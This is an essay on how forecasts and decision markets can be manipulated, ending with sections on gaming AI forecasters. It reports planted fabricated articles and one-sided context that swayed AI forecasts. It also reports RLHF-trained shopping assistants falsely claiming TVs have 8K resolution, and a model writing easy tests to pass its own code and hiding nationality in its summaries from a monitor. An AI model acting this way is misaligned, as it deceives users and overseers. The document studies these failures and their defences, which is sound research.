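Some forecasting errors can be found without measuring the outcome, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. The probability that colds halve by 2050 must be at least as high as the probability that they halve by 2040, because the longer period includes the shorter one. A fall of at least 25 percent must be at least as likely as a fall of at least 50 percent. The probabilities that something happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100 percent. A system that gives 7 percent for success and, when asked separately, 96 percent for failure would have had a better total Brier score with 5.5 and 94.5 percent, whichever happened.

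Conditional forecasts give another check. Suppose a system gives a 20 percent chance that regulators approve a broad cold vaccine by 2035. It also forecasts a 30 percent chance that colds will halve by 2040 if the vaccine is approved, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Its overall forecast that colds will halve should then be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6 percent. Revisions should also be unpredictable. If a system's forecasts for long-range projects nearly always fall over the following year, the board should expect the next one to fall too, and lower it now.

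Passing these checks doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. A system's forecasts can be consistent with each other but based on a mistaken view of colds, and developers could train a system to pass the checks without teaching it anything about colds. Failing them is more informative, because it means at least one of the numbers is wrong.

The board can also score the steps in a forecaster's argument. FutureSearch based its argument partly on the project's own plan, which put a commercial product at least five to seven years away, and partly on the time needed for late-stage trials and regulatory approval. Forecasters could put probabilities on those steps, most of which would settle long before 2040. FutureSearch also warned that the main question may never settle, because the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its whole population.

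## Manipulating betting markets that decide policy

A preschool operator who will receive a $1 million grant if the price in a decision market is high enough has a strong reason to want a wrong forecast. The operator can get the grant dishonestly by trading to push the price up, changing the result that settles the bets, or writing the proposal so that even honest traders' prices favour it.

When a trader pushes the price up or down, others can profit by reversing the move, but not by betting against an operator who tampers with the result. If the bets settle on test scores and traders expect the operator to leak the test to parents, they profit by betting on high scores, so the expected cheating raises the price.

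### Why binding decisions raise the stakes

Suppose a district funds a preschool whenever the price in the pass market closes at least $2 above the price in the fail market. The asset pays $1 for each point of the pupils' average score, and informed traders expect 60 points with or without the preschool, so the district should keep its money. The preschool's operator can still get the funding by offering to buy at $62 in the pass market from anyone who will sell. The operator loses an average of $2 on each unit, so if traders sell 50,000 units, it loses $100,000 and collects $1 million in funding.

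If the grant were $10 million, the attack would be worth ten times as much, but a trader who sold at $62 would still expect to make $2. The manipulator's gain grows with the money at stake in the decision, while traders who correct the price earn only their trading profit. Taxpayers together lose the whole grant, but no single taxpayer loses enough to make studying the market worthwhile. The operator collects the grant this year, while the sellers may wait years for the bets to settle.

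Manipulating the price is worth less when a board only consults it and may overrule it, because the manipulation may not change the decision. A rule that binds the board to the price gives manipulators reason to push it harder, and whatever they lose goes to the traders on the other side. Hanson's defence of decision markets depends on that transfer.

### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

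The writer Matt Yglesias warned that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a climate betting market if that helped to defeat clean-energy laws. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that their money would improve the market. Manipulators trade for reasons unrelated to what the asset is worth, so well-informed traders can expect to profit from them. That expected profit attracts more informed traders and encourages more research.

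Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, adapt a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's simplest version, one trader knows what the asset is worth, others buy and sell at random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of everyone's orders. The informed trader's expected profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u,$$

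where σ<sub>v</sub> measures how uncertain everyone else is about the asset's value and σ<sub>u</sub> is the typical size of the random trading. The price removes half of the uncertainty, measured as a variance, however large σ<sub>u</sub> is, because the informed trader places bigger orders when there are more random ones to hide among.

Suppose that σ<sub>v</sub> is $10 and random trades typically add up to 1,000 units. Knowing the true value is then worth $5,000, so nobody will pay $10,000 for a study of the preschool. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades raise the typical total to 3,000 units, that knowledge is worth $15,000. Someone then commissions the study, and the price becomes more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

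In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator also cares about how close the price is to a target. The average target doesn't affect prices because other traders allow for it. If they know that the manipulator wants a high price, they attribute part of any buying to the manipulator and discount it. Uncertainty about the target acts like random trading, and more uncertainty can raise average accuracy.

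The argument holds only if other traders expect a manipulator and know roughly what the manipulator wants. Research must also be able to uncover the truth, and traders must have enough money, and be willing to take enough risk, to act on it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), which gives an earlier version of the argument, explicitly assumes that traders are risk-neutral. Its result is also an average over everything a manipulator might want. Hanson accepts that a particular purchase moves the price and that the argument is not "an absolute guarantee". A board that makes 40 decisions a year might get more accurate prices overall but still make its worst mistake on the largest grant, where the applicant could afford to spend the most on manipulation.

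### Laboratory tests

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out the payoff. In some sessions the organisers paid certain traders, the manipulators, more when the median price was higher. The other traders knew that the manipulators wanted to raise the price and allowed for it, and the manipulators had no lasting effect on the accuracy of prices.

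*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes an experiment in which manipulators tried to mislead people outside the market, who had to guess an asset's value from its price. The manipulators earned a bonus according to how many observers guessed the value they were promoting. They tried to distort prices, but the observers' guesses were no worse than without manipulators.

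Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, thought that these manipulators had too little reason to try, because they paid for their own trading losses and each could leave the expensive work to the others. Deck and colleagues therefore ran a market with eight ordinary traders, each given a hint that was right two times in three, and a single manipulator who held a third of all the money. The manipulator knew the true value, earned nothing from trading and was paid only for misleading observers, who invested based on what they saw in the market.

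The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 and 0.59 in the two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them. In that session, unaccepted offers to buy and sell still contained some information, but trading prices contained almost none. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, and deliberately gave the manipulators an advantage. Their design fits a manipulator who doesn't care about money, such as a terrorist hiding a target. A preschool operator does care, but would accept any loss smaller than the grant.

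### Pushing 817 real markets

Prices in real markets recover from manipulation more slowly than early laboratory results suggest. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose at random whether to bet each price up or down by 5 percentage points or leave it alone. The bets were unrelated to the likely outcomes, so in an efficient market their effect should soon have disappeared.

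| Time after the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from prices. Someone who would have guessed 40 percent may see a price of 45 percent and conclude that other people know something. Prices recovered faster where traders had more information. After a week, the gap had closed by 33 percent in markets with an above-average number of traders and by 17 percent in the others. It had closed by 47 percent where Metaculus carried the same question and by 23 percent elsewhere, though chance could more easily explain that difference.

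Most of these markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. In a follow-up, they spent an average of about $16 each to push 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Prices again recovered only partly during the week. Rasooly and Rozzi think their method understates the problem, because they placed one bet per market and a determined manipulator could keep buying.

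None of these markets decided anything. Traders had no reason to expect a manipulator, so the experiment lacked a condition that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on. A market that controlled a grant would probably attract more traders on both sides. But a manipulator needs to keep the price wrong only until the decision, which came after four days in Uniswap's conditional market. The total trading there was worth less than the grant, so a lending service could have bought everything on offer, lost its whole stake and still come out ahead, unless its buying had attracted many more sellers.

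### What it costs to hold a price

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, calculates how many sellers a market needs to deter manipulation when an organisation governs itself by conditional markets in its own token, as MetaDAO does. In its example, a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2 percent higher in the pass market than in the fail market. Someone proposes that the organisation pay $1 million to the proposer's own consulting company for unnecessary work. Sceptical traders value the token at $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. The proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 for every unit that others sell.

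If *Q* is the number of units that others sell, the cost of the attack is

$$(p_{held}-p_{fair})\times Q.$$

Suppose traders sell 10 million units. The attack costs $0.04 × 10 million = $400,000, and the proposer is $600,000 better off. To make the attack unprofitable, traders would have to sell more than $1 million ÷ $0.04 = 25 million units. If the organisation had 50 million tokens and the payment were the only harm, that would be half of all tokens in existence.

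The proposer pays this cost only if the proposal passes. A failed attack costs little more than the fee for submitting a proposal, because the exchange refunds the pass-market trades, and the proposer can try again. A high fee would discourage repeated attempts, but Hanson's example for national laws, a $100,000 fee repaid tenfold if the proposal passes, would also add $900,000 to the gain from forcing a proposal through.

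In the simplest markets, only people who own the token can sell it, and the post argues that many owners would rather keep their tokens than take cash, even if they think the proposal is slightly harmful. This is a little puzzling, because an owner could sell at $1.02 and buy back at about $0.98 once the payment had gone through. It makes more sense if owners aren't sure they could buy back at $0.98, or if fees, taxes and inattention keep them from trading. An exchange could also let people sell tokens they don't own, which would bring in far more opponents, but they would lose money whenever the proposer knew something good that they didn't.

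The proposer can even create that risk for them. In another of the post's cases, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver, under terms that make delivery optional. Without the partnership, the token would be worth $0.99, so holding the price at $1.02 costs $0.03 a unit. If traders sell 4 million units, the attack costs $120,000, and the proposer takes the payment and skips the work. If traders sell 10 million units, the attack would cost $300,000, so delivering is cheaper. Once the proposer delivers, the high price is fair, and the traders whose selling led to the delivery make no profit.

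One reader replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical, because people would sell at a much lower price than the post assumes. The reader argued that an organisation that pays off one raider should expect others, like a country that pays a small tribute and then has no natural point at which to refuse more. As an example, the reader described a developer who had asked Kleros for a job at above the market rate. The hire might have cost 1 or 2 percent of the organisation's value, but the reader would have valued the token 5 to 10 percent lower if it went through.

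If the fair pass price is between $0.95 and $0.90, the proposer overpays by $0.07 to $0.12 per unit, and the break-even point falls from 25 million units to between 14 million and 8 million. The post's author answered that approving one bad proposal doesn't weaken the rule for the next one, since every proposal still has to clear the same 2 percent. If an approval only reveals that the organisation was already easy to rob, the discount is decision selection bias, though here the bias would help protect the treasury.

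### Proposals that make honest prices mislead

A proposer can also win without overpaying for anything. In one of the post's examples, a company that supplies trading liquidity asks for a $500,000 renewal grant, although its services are worth only $100,000. Traders value the token at $0.99 if the grant passes. The company then threatens to withdraw abruptly if it doesn't get the money, which lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The pass price now has to reach only $0.965 × 1.02 = $0.984, so the proposal passes even though both prices reflect traders' real valuations. An organisation known never to give in to threats would receive fewer of them, but one that always picks the option with the better price can't make that commitment. A preschool operator could use the same tactic by threatening to close its existing classes mid-year.

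A vague proposal can keep opponents from trading. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for an arrangement whose details must stay confidential until approval. A sceptic thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the deal is bad and the token is worth $0.994, and a 40 percent chance that it is excellent and the token is worth $1.08. Selling a million tokens at $1.02 would gain $26,000 in the bad case and lose $60,000 in the good one. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't sell, despite thinking the deal is probably bad.

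Timing can also help a weak proposal. For example, a $600,000 advertising campaign might be worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins in and $100,000 if it doesn't. If the chance of the exchange joining is 20 percent, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. When the exchange's decision is due while the market is open, decision selection bias can raise the pass price before the news arrives. The harm is greater if the rule averages prices over the whole trading period, because the high early prices still count after bad news.

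### Putting reviewers in front of the market

Most of the post's remedies depend on human reviewers, who would reject vague proposals, penalise threats and refuse contracts that make delivery optional. Bets that count only when the decision is made at random would help with badly timed proposals, but the post still calls for reviewers to screen out undisclosed information. It concludes that every known design needs reviewers, and that they become a target themselves. Reviewers could let their own bad proposals through to the market and block the proposals meant to stop them.

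This weakens the case for futarchy but doesn't defeat it. Reviewers who can only block proposals have less power than a council that chooses the grants, because the proposals they let through still need a high enough market price. Securities regulators police disclosure without setting share prices, and most people think stock markets are better for it. But to decide whether a $500,000 renewal is a fair price or extortion, a reviewer must first estimate what the service is worth, which the market was supposed to do. Reviewers may also serve their own interests, which was Hanson's objection to official advisers. MetaDAO already accepts some of this trade-off by letting its key-holders cancel proposals.

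### Changing the result

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the final seconds to push its price up to the starting level. This looks difficult because, in a typical window, people traded about $105,000 of contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

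However, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that net orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about half after the launch. When the bet was close to even, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds. A price move caused by real news would have lasted longer.

Dai and colleagues then classed the 10 percent of windows with the most unusual late orders, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the late orders in these windows ran against a side that traders had given at least a 90 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. Over two months, 821 trading accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, where small traders lost $7.6 million, and roughly broke even in the others.

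These figures somewhat overstate the certainty because they partly result from how the researchers sorted the data. Heavy late selling lowers the price whatever the sellers' motive, so those windows were bound to contain more upsets. Dai and colleagues also selected the 821 accounts by their profits, without direct evidence of intent.

A rule change provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket stopped settling the bets on a single price reading and began using an average, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push now moves the result by only a sixth as much. The surge in late orders largely disappeared. The 921 accounts identified by the same sorting method made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had also settled on single readings, but it had shown little sign of manipulation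 before the change, presumably because a last-second push is less likely to alter the outcome over a longer window.

Someone may have tampered with the temperature readings at a Paris weather station that Polymarket used to settle bets on daily highs. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April, each time setting the day's high. France's weather office noticed the heavy betting and went to the police. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made thousands of dollars. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, a notice from the French gambling regulator,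 ANJ.

The reports describe suspected tampering that has not been proven. But a daily high is especially easy to manipulate, since one false reading from one instrument is enough to change it. The median reading from several stations would barely have moved. Airport staff also rely on the sensor for safety, so tampering with it to win a bet can harm people who never placed one.

One trader would find it hard to move a national welfare score built from millions of tax records, but much easier to move a single preschool's test scores. Suppose 18 of the operator's 20 pupils average 62 points and the other two average 42, so the overall average is 60. If the operator persuades those two pupils' parents to keep them home on test day, the average rises to 62. This achieves the 2-point gain the district's rule requires without the operator buying any contracts. Traders who foresaw this would have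 correctly priced the asset at $62. Someone who had bet against the preschool would instead have a reason to lower its scores, perhaps by hiring away its best teacher.

### What suspicion does to good prices

Decision-makers' suspicion that a market was manipulated can also do damage, even when it wasn't. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), eight people traded in a laboratory while four "managers" watched the prices. One of three possible states was true, and the traders' combined information was enough to identify it. The managers then voted to adopt one of three policies or keep the status quo. Each manager gained 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and gained 100 under the status quo. Backing a policy was therefore worthwhile for managers who were at least 62.5 percent sure that it matched the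 true state.

In some rounds, two of the traders earned a bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Some groups knew whether these manipulators were present in each round, while the others knew only that there was a 50 percent chance.

| | Highest price showed the true state | Managers' votes that followed the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% |
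| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

In the second row, the prices were as good as in the first, but the managers used them less. Their votes earned 63 percent of what they would have earned by always following the highest price. When manipulators were present, the managers' votes earned less on average than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Always following the highest price would have earned more than 100 units, because the highest price was right more often than the required 62.5 percent of the time. But many managers voted against the market, even when one price was far above the others and almost always right.

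On average, the managers would have done better in all four versions if a rule had bound them to follow the highest price. This supports Hanson's preference for letting prices decide, and it shows a disadvantage of leaving a board free to overrule them. But each manipulator in this experiment started with the same 200 units of cash as every other trader. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, where the manipulator had a third of the money, the price gave almost no useful information. Whether a binding rule would help a board therefore depends on how much the applicant can spend, which the board may not know.

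## What happens when plans are chosen to please an AI forecaster

A preschool operator can't raise an AI system's forecast by trading, as it could a market price, but it can learn what kinds of plan the system rates highly. Suppose the school board invites 100 preschool plans, asks an AI forecaster how much each would raise its pupils' adult earnings, and funds the plan with the highest forecast. That plan will usually raise earnings by less than forecast, even if every operator is honest.

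### The optimizer's curse

Let *v* be a plan's true value relative to the average plan, scaled so that true values have a standard deviation of 1. The forecast is *f* = *v* + *e*, where the error *e* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, and is independent of the plan's value and of the other errors. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²). If values and errors both follow bell curves, so do the forecasts, and the highest of 100 forecasts averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5 × √(1 + *s*²).

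Part of that number is luck. True values supply 1 of the 1 + *s*² units of variance in the forecasts, and on average the same fraction of any forecast is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid f]=\frac{f}{1+s^2}.$$

| Typical forecast error (*s*) | Top forecast out of 100 | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The best of the 100 plans has a true value of about 2.5 on average. As forecast errors grow, the plan the board chooses has a higher predicted value but a lower true value.

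James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that if the forecasts are all equally uncertain, the board should still pick the option with the highest one, but should assume that this forecast is probably too high. The exaggeration also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that when all the options are equally good, the best-looking of three seems better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error on average, and the best-looking of 30 by about two.

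The remedy is to multiply every forecast by 1/(1 + *s*²) before using it. With *s* = 1, the top forecast of 3.5 shrinks to 1.8, which is what the plan will deliver on average. When all the errors are equally large, this doesn't change the ranking, but it may change whether the top plan looks worth funding.

When some forecasts are less reliable than others, shrinking also changes the ranking. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 for the other half. The charity with the highest estimate came from the less reliable half 93 percent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many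 lives. Shrinking the estimates, by multiplying the more reliable ones by 0.8 and the less reliable ones by 0.2, saved even more.

In a simulation the programmer knows *s*, but the board would have to estimate it from past forecasts whose results are known. titotal notes that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes no general correction for the curse because these quantities are so hard to determine, though it multiplies one study's estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13. Companies that run many experiments are better placed. Mudd et al. (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a form of shrinking reduced bias in real tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

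### Searching for the forecaster's mistakes

Shrinking works because the forecast errors are random. Suppose one operator has an average plan, with a true value of 0, and uses a language model to write 10,000 versions that differ only in wording. The operator runs each version through the board's forecaster and submits the one with the highest forecast. If *s* = 1 and the errors are independent, that forecast averages about 3.9, compared with 3.5 for the highest forecast among 100 honest plans. Shrinking cuts it to about 1.9, which is still above the plan's true value of 0. Every other forecast also shrinks by half, so the reworded plan still ranks first.

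FutureSearch charged $8 for its forecast about colds. At that price, a search that used 10,000 forecasts would cost $80,000, which is a good investment for a $1 million grant.

The example assumes that every rewording draws a new error, which overstates how much the operator can gain. Much of the error about a preschool would come from what the system has learned about preschools in general, and that part would stay the same in every version. If wording accounts for only a quarter of the error variance, the search adds about 1.9 instead of 3.9. An average plan would then usually lose, but one with a true value of 1.7, roughly the fifth best of the 100, would score as high as the usual winner.

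If all 100 operators searched equally hard, every forecast would rise by about the same amount and the ranking would barely change, but a fixed threshold would stop being useful because nearly every plan would clear it. The ranking becomes less reliable when some operators search more than others, because the board then rewards those with the most money and patience for searching. Operators can also search slowly and without intending to, by copying the phrasing of last year's winners, much as product teams drift towards whatever moves their metric.

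### Changing what the forecaster reads

AI forecasters also read the web, where anyone can publish. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran three forecasting systems on 500 settled ForecastBench questions, with a private collection of 17.4 million news articles to search. The researchers then added fabricated articles to the collection.

With one fabricated article per question, 56 percent of the forecasts that could cross the 50 percent line in the intended direction did so. Rerunning the same system without fabricated articles flipped about 12 percent. With five fabricated articles per question, the best system's Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. One system's forecast that the football club Nice would win the French league rose from 25 percent to 85 percent after it read fabricated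 articles, while the market's estimate was 1 percent. Labelling the articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites made no difference.

The three models were small and forecast poorly even without fabricated articles. All of them did worse than giving every question a 15 percent chance, the share that turned out to be yes. Lu and Zhang concede that larger models may be more sceptical. But a forecast like 85 percent for Nice looks absurd because there is a market price to compare it with, and a forecast about a local preschool would have no such price.

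An operator may be able to sway an AI forecaster without fabricating evidence, by choosing which documents it sees. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave AI agents sets of ordinary documents that only the selection made one-sided. This shifted the decisions of some models with public weights, and a warning about where the documents came from didn't reliably help. But in three deployed versions of the coding agent Codex, no single shift was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. All the documents concerned one invented case about remote work, so the results may not carry over to other questions.

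*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) ran a similar test on a real political question, whether to recall an official. On a scale where positive numbers favour the recall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged −0.11 by itself and +0.16 after reading ten comments in favour. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also leaned against the recall, and across the three models the comments almost removed that lean.

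Forecasters that work from numbers have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that small, deliberate changes to past data damaged forecasts far more than random noise did. The models they tested included GPT-4 and others of its age. They were trying to make the forecasts less accurate, whereas an operator editing attendance records would want a higher forecast, which may be easier or harder to produce.

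*The Illusion of Choice* tested people and AI agents on decisions with known right answers, which they made with help from a system that looks up documents and summarises them. When the researchers corrupted the documents and told the system to slant its summaries, accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Agents also corrected their decisions after new evidence 93 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people. But they were worse at telling whether anyone had manipulated them, raising false alarms 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. A board that rejected every plan its AI system flagged as suspicious could reject nearly half the honest ones.

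None of these studies tested a forecaster used to set policy. The researchers wrote or chose the misleading material themselves, and nobody stood to win a grant. Real operators would have stronger motives and more time, but the board would have staff who could call the school to check its claims.

### Forecasts as training signals

AI developers face the same problem as the board when they train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. A rating given as soon as the conversation ends is a forecast of how useful the model's advice will turn out to be.

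Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants this way, using a larger language model to play the customers. During training, the ratings rose while the customers' real benefit fell. In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The trained assistant claims that two of them do.

Their alternative is to have a model simulate the purchase and to ask for the rating only after the customer learns whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. They scored the real benefit as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

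| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either assistant.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation helps even when it is inaccurate. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't earn a better score by exaggerating. This addresses exaggeration well, but it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. A simulation can easily get right whether a television has 8K resolution, but simulating preschool pupils' lives up to the age of 30 would be a long-range forecast with large errors. Training on that forecast would favour whatever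 plans it overrates.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. They address tasks with several steps, where an early step can corrupt the result that the developer later measures. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the early step according to what follows from it. Under their method, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, and the model's reward for that step depends only on this judgement, not on what happens afterwards.

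In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which scored points for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then wrote programs that passed them but failed better tests the researchers had held back. The new method produced better programs, although their measured score was lower.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor found almost no mention of it. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances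 more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With the new method, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference.

The hidden signals came back when the researchers based the reward on a result instead of the overseer's judgement. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct.

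The two papers disagree because they start from different weaknesses. In the shop, the result was sound but the rater's opinion was easy to sway. In the loan task, the result was flawed because it rewarded a shortcut that the researchers had forbidden. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method can't stop a model from flattering its overseer, because flattery takes only one step, and they would use other methods to prevent it. They still consider judging by foresight safer for future systems that outperform people, but in early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

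School operators can leak the test if the board pays them by test scores, or write misleading plans if it pays them by forecast. Paying them by students' adult earnings would be better than either, because earnings in tax records are hard to fake, but the board would have to wait 25 years for the result. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets as one possible source of the overseer's judgement, though a market in test scores would price in any expected leak.

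Relying on foresight also rules out some good plans, even when everyone is honest. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer relying on foresight would have marked it down. A board that funds only what its forecaster expects to work will similarly turn down the occasional strange programme that would have worked.

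### Defences

Searching for the wording that gets the best forecast is the easiest trick to block. The board can rewrite each plan several times in a standard format and average the forecasts. The forecaster then never sees the operator's wording. Rewriting wouldn't remove false claims, so staff would still have to check the facts.

The board could also keep secret which system it uses, or draw one at random each round. An operator would then have to search for a high-scoring wording on another system and hope the two make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the operator's system overrates a wording by 3.9, the board's system will overrate it by about 3.1. With a correlation of 0.2, the board's system will overrate it by only about 0.8.

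The closest evidence on how much it helps to keep a forecaster's underlying model secret comes from Lu and Zhang, who used one model to write fabricated articles. Compared with balanced articles, these raised forecasts by 18 percentage points in a system built on the same model and by 13 points in a system built on a model from a different family. Secrecy would therefore have reduced the attack's effect by less than a third, although one system may have been easier to mislead for other reasons.

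Averaging forecasts from several systems runs into the same difficulty. With one forecaster and *s* = 1, the winning plan has a true value of 1.8. With five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, that rises only to 1.85. If the correlation were 0.2, it would be 2.15. The harm comes from errors that all the systems make about the same plans, such as overrating any plan that cites a lot of studies. Errors that apply equally to every plan don't change the ranking. Five systems built on similar language models are likely to overrate the same plans. A surrogate index calculated from the district's own records would have different errors, and so would the judgments of a few experienced teachers who visit the school.

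Lu and Zhang tried three defences against planted articles, and each worked until the attacker adapted. The most promising one made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. This improved accuracy when nobody was attacking, and cut the effect of five fabricated articles from about 21 points to 13. A median protects the forecast only while most of the articles are genuine, and on an obscure local question there may be few genuine ones. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a paper on AI systems that trade shares, argues that a filter reading each item in isolation can't catch more false stories without blocking more real breaking news. It suggests checking each item against other sources and limiting how much the system can stake on an unconfirmed claim. The board could likewise limit how far any one unconfirmed claim can move a forecast.

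Alexander proposes on Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters bet against one another. He expects companies, governments or the training data to bias some systems, and thinks people will need an answer that doesn't depend on trusting any one system. Under his proposal, people should believe whichever system wins the others' money. Because AI labour is cheap, hundreds of agents could bet on every question, including small ones that human traders ignore.

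The main attraction for the board is that an agent could profit by spotting padded plans, whereas nobody earns anything by pointing out that a single forecaster has been fooled. Alexander reports that one founder's system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, so AI traders can evidently find mistakes in prices when bets settle soon. But if all the agents share a mistake, nobody will bet against it. When a bet takes 25 years to settle, the biased systems also keep their money and their influence on the price for most of that time.

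### Finding errors when results take decades

An audit that compares old forecasts with what happened can need hundreds of programmes to detect a small exaggeration. Suppose the board's forecaster predicts that the programmes it funds will raise earnings by 5 percent on average, but the true figure is 3 percent because operators have learned to write plans that get higher forecasts. Each programme has 60 pupils who won a place by lottery and 60 applicants who lost. If earnings vary between people by about 70 percent of the average, the measured effect of a single programme has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points. The board would need results from about 320 programmes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point exaggeration.

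At 40 programmes a year, that means eight years of programmes, each followed for 25 years. The board would detect the problem about 33 years after it started, having made some 1,300 decisions. If the forecasts were 10 points too high, the first year's 40 programmes would be enough to detect it, but the board would still have to wait 25 years for their outcomes.

Auditing only the results that arrive early can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in back-tests. The question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be settled by 2025 only if the answer is yes, so including it in a 2025 test gives away the answer. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known test had this flaw. For a preschool programme, the result most likely to arrive early is closure, so an audit after five years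 would be full of failures and would make the forecaster look too optimistic even if it wasn't.

If the board switches to the forecaster with the best recent record, it may pick one that gambled. Paleka and colleagues point out that gambling can improve a system's chance of topping a ranking. Before an election with even odds, a system can assume that one side will win and answer every related question accordingly. Half the time, it will score much better than an honest system that gave sensible probabilities. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to choosing forecasters as well as plans, because the board would be picking the highest of many noisy scores.

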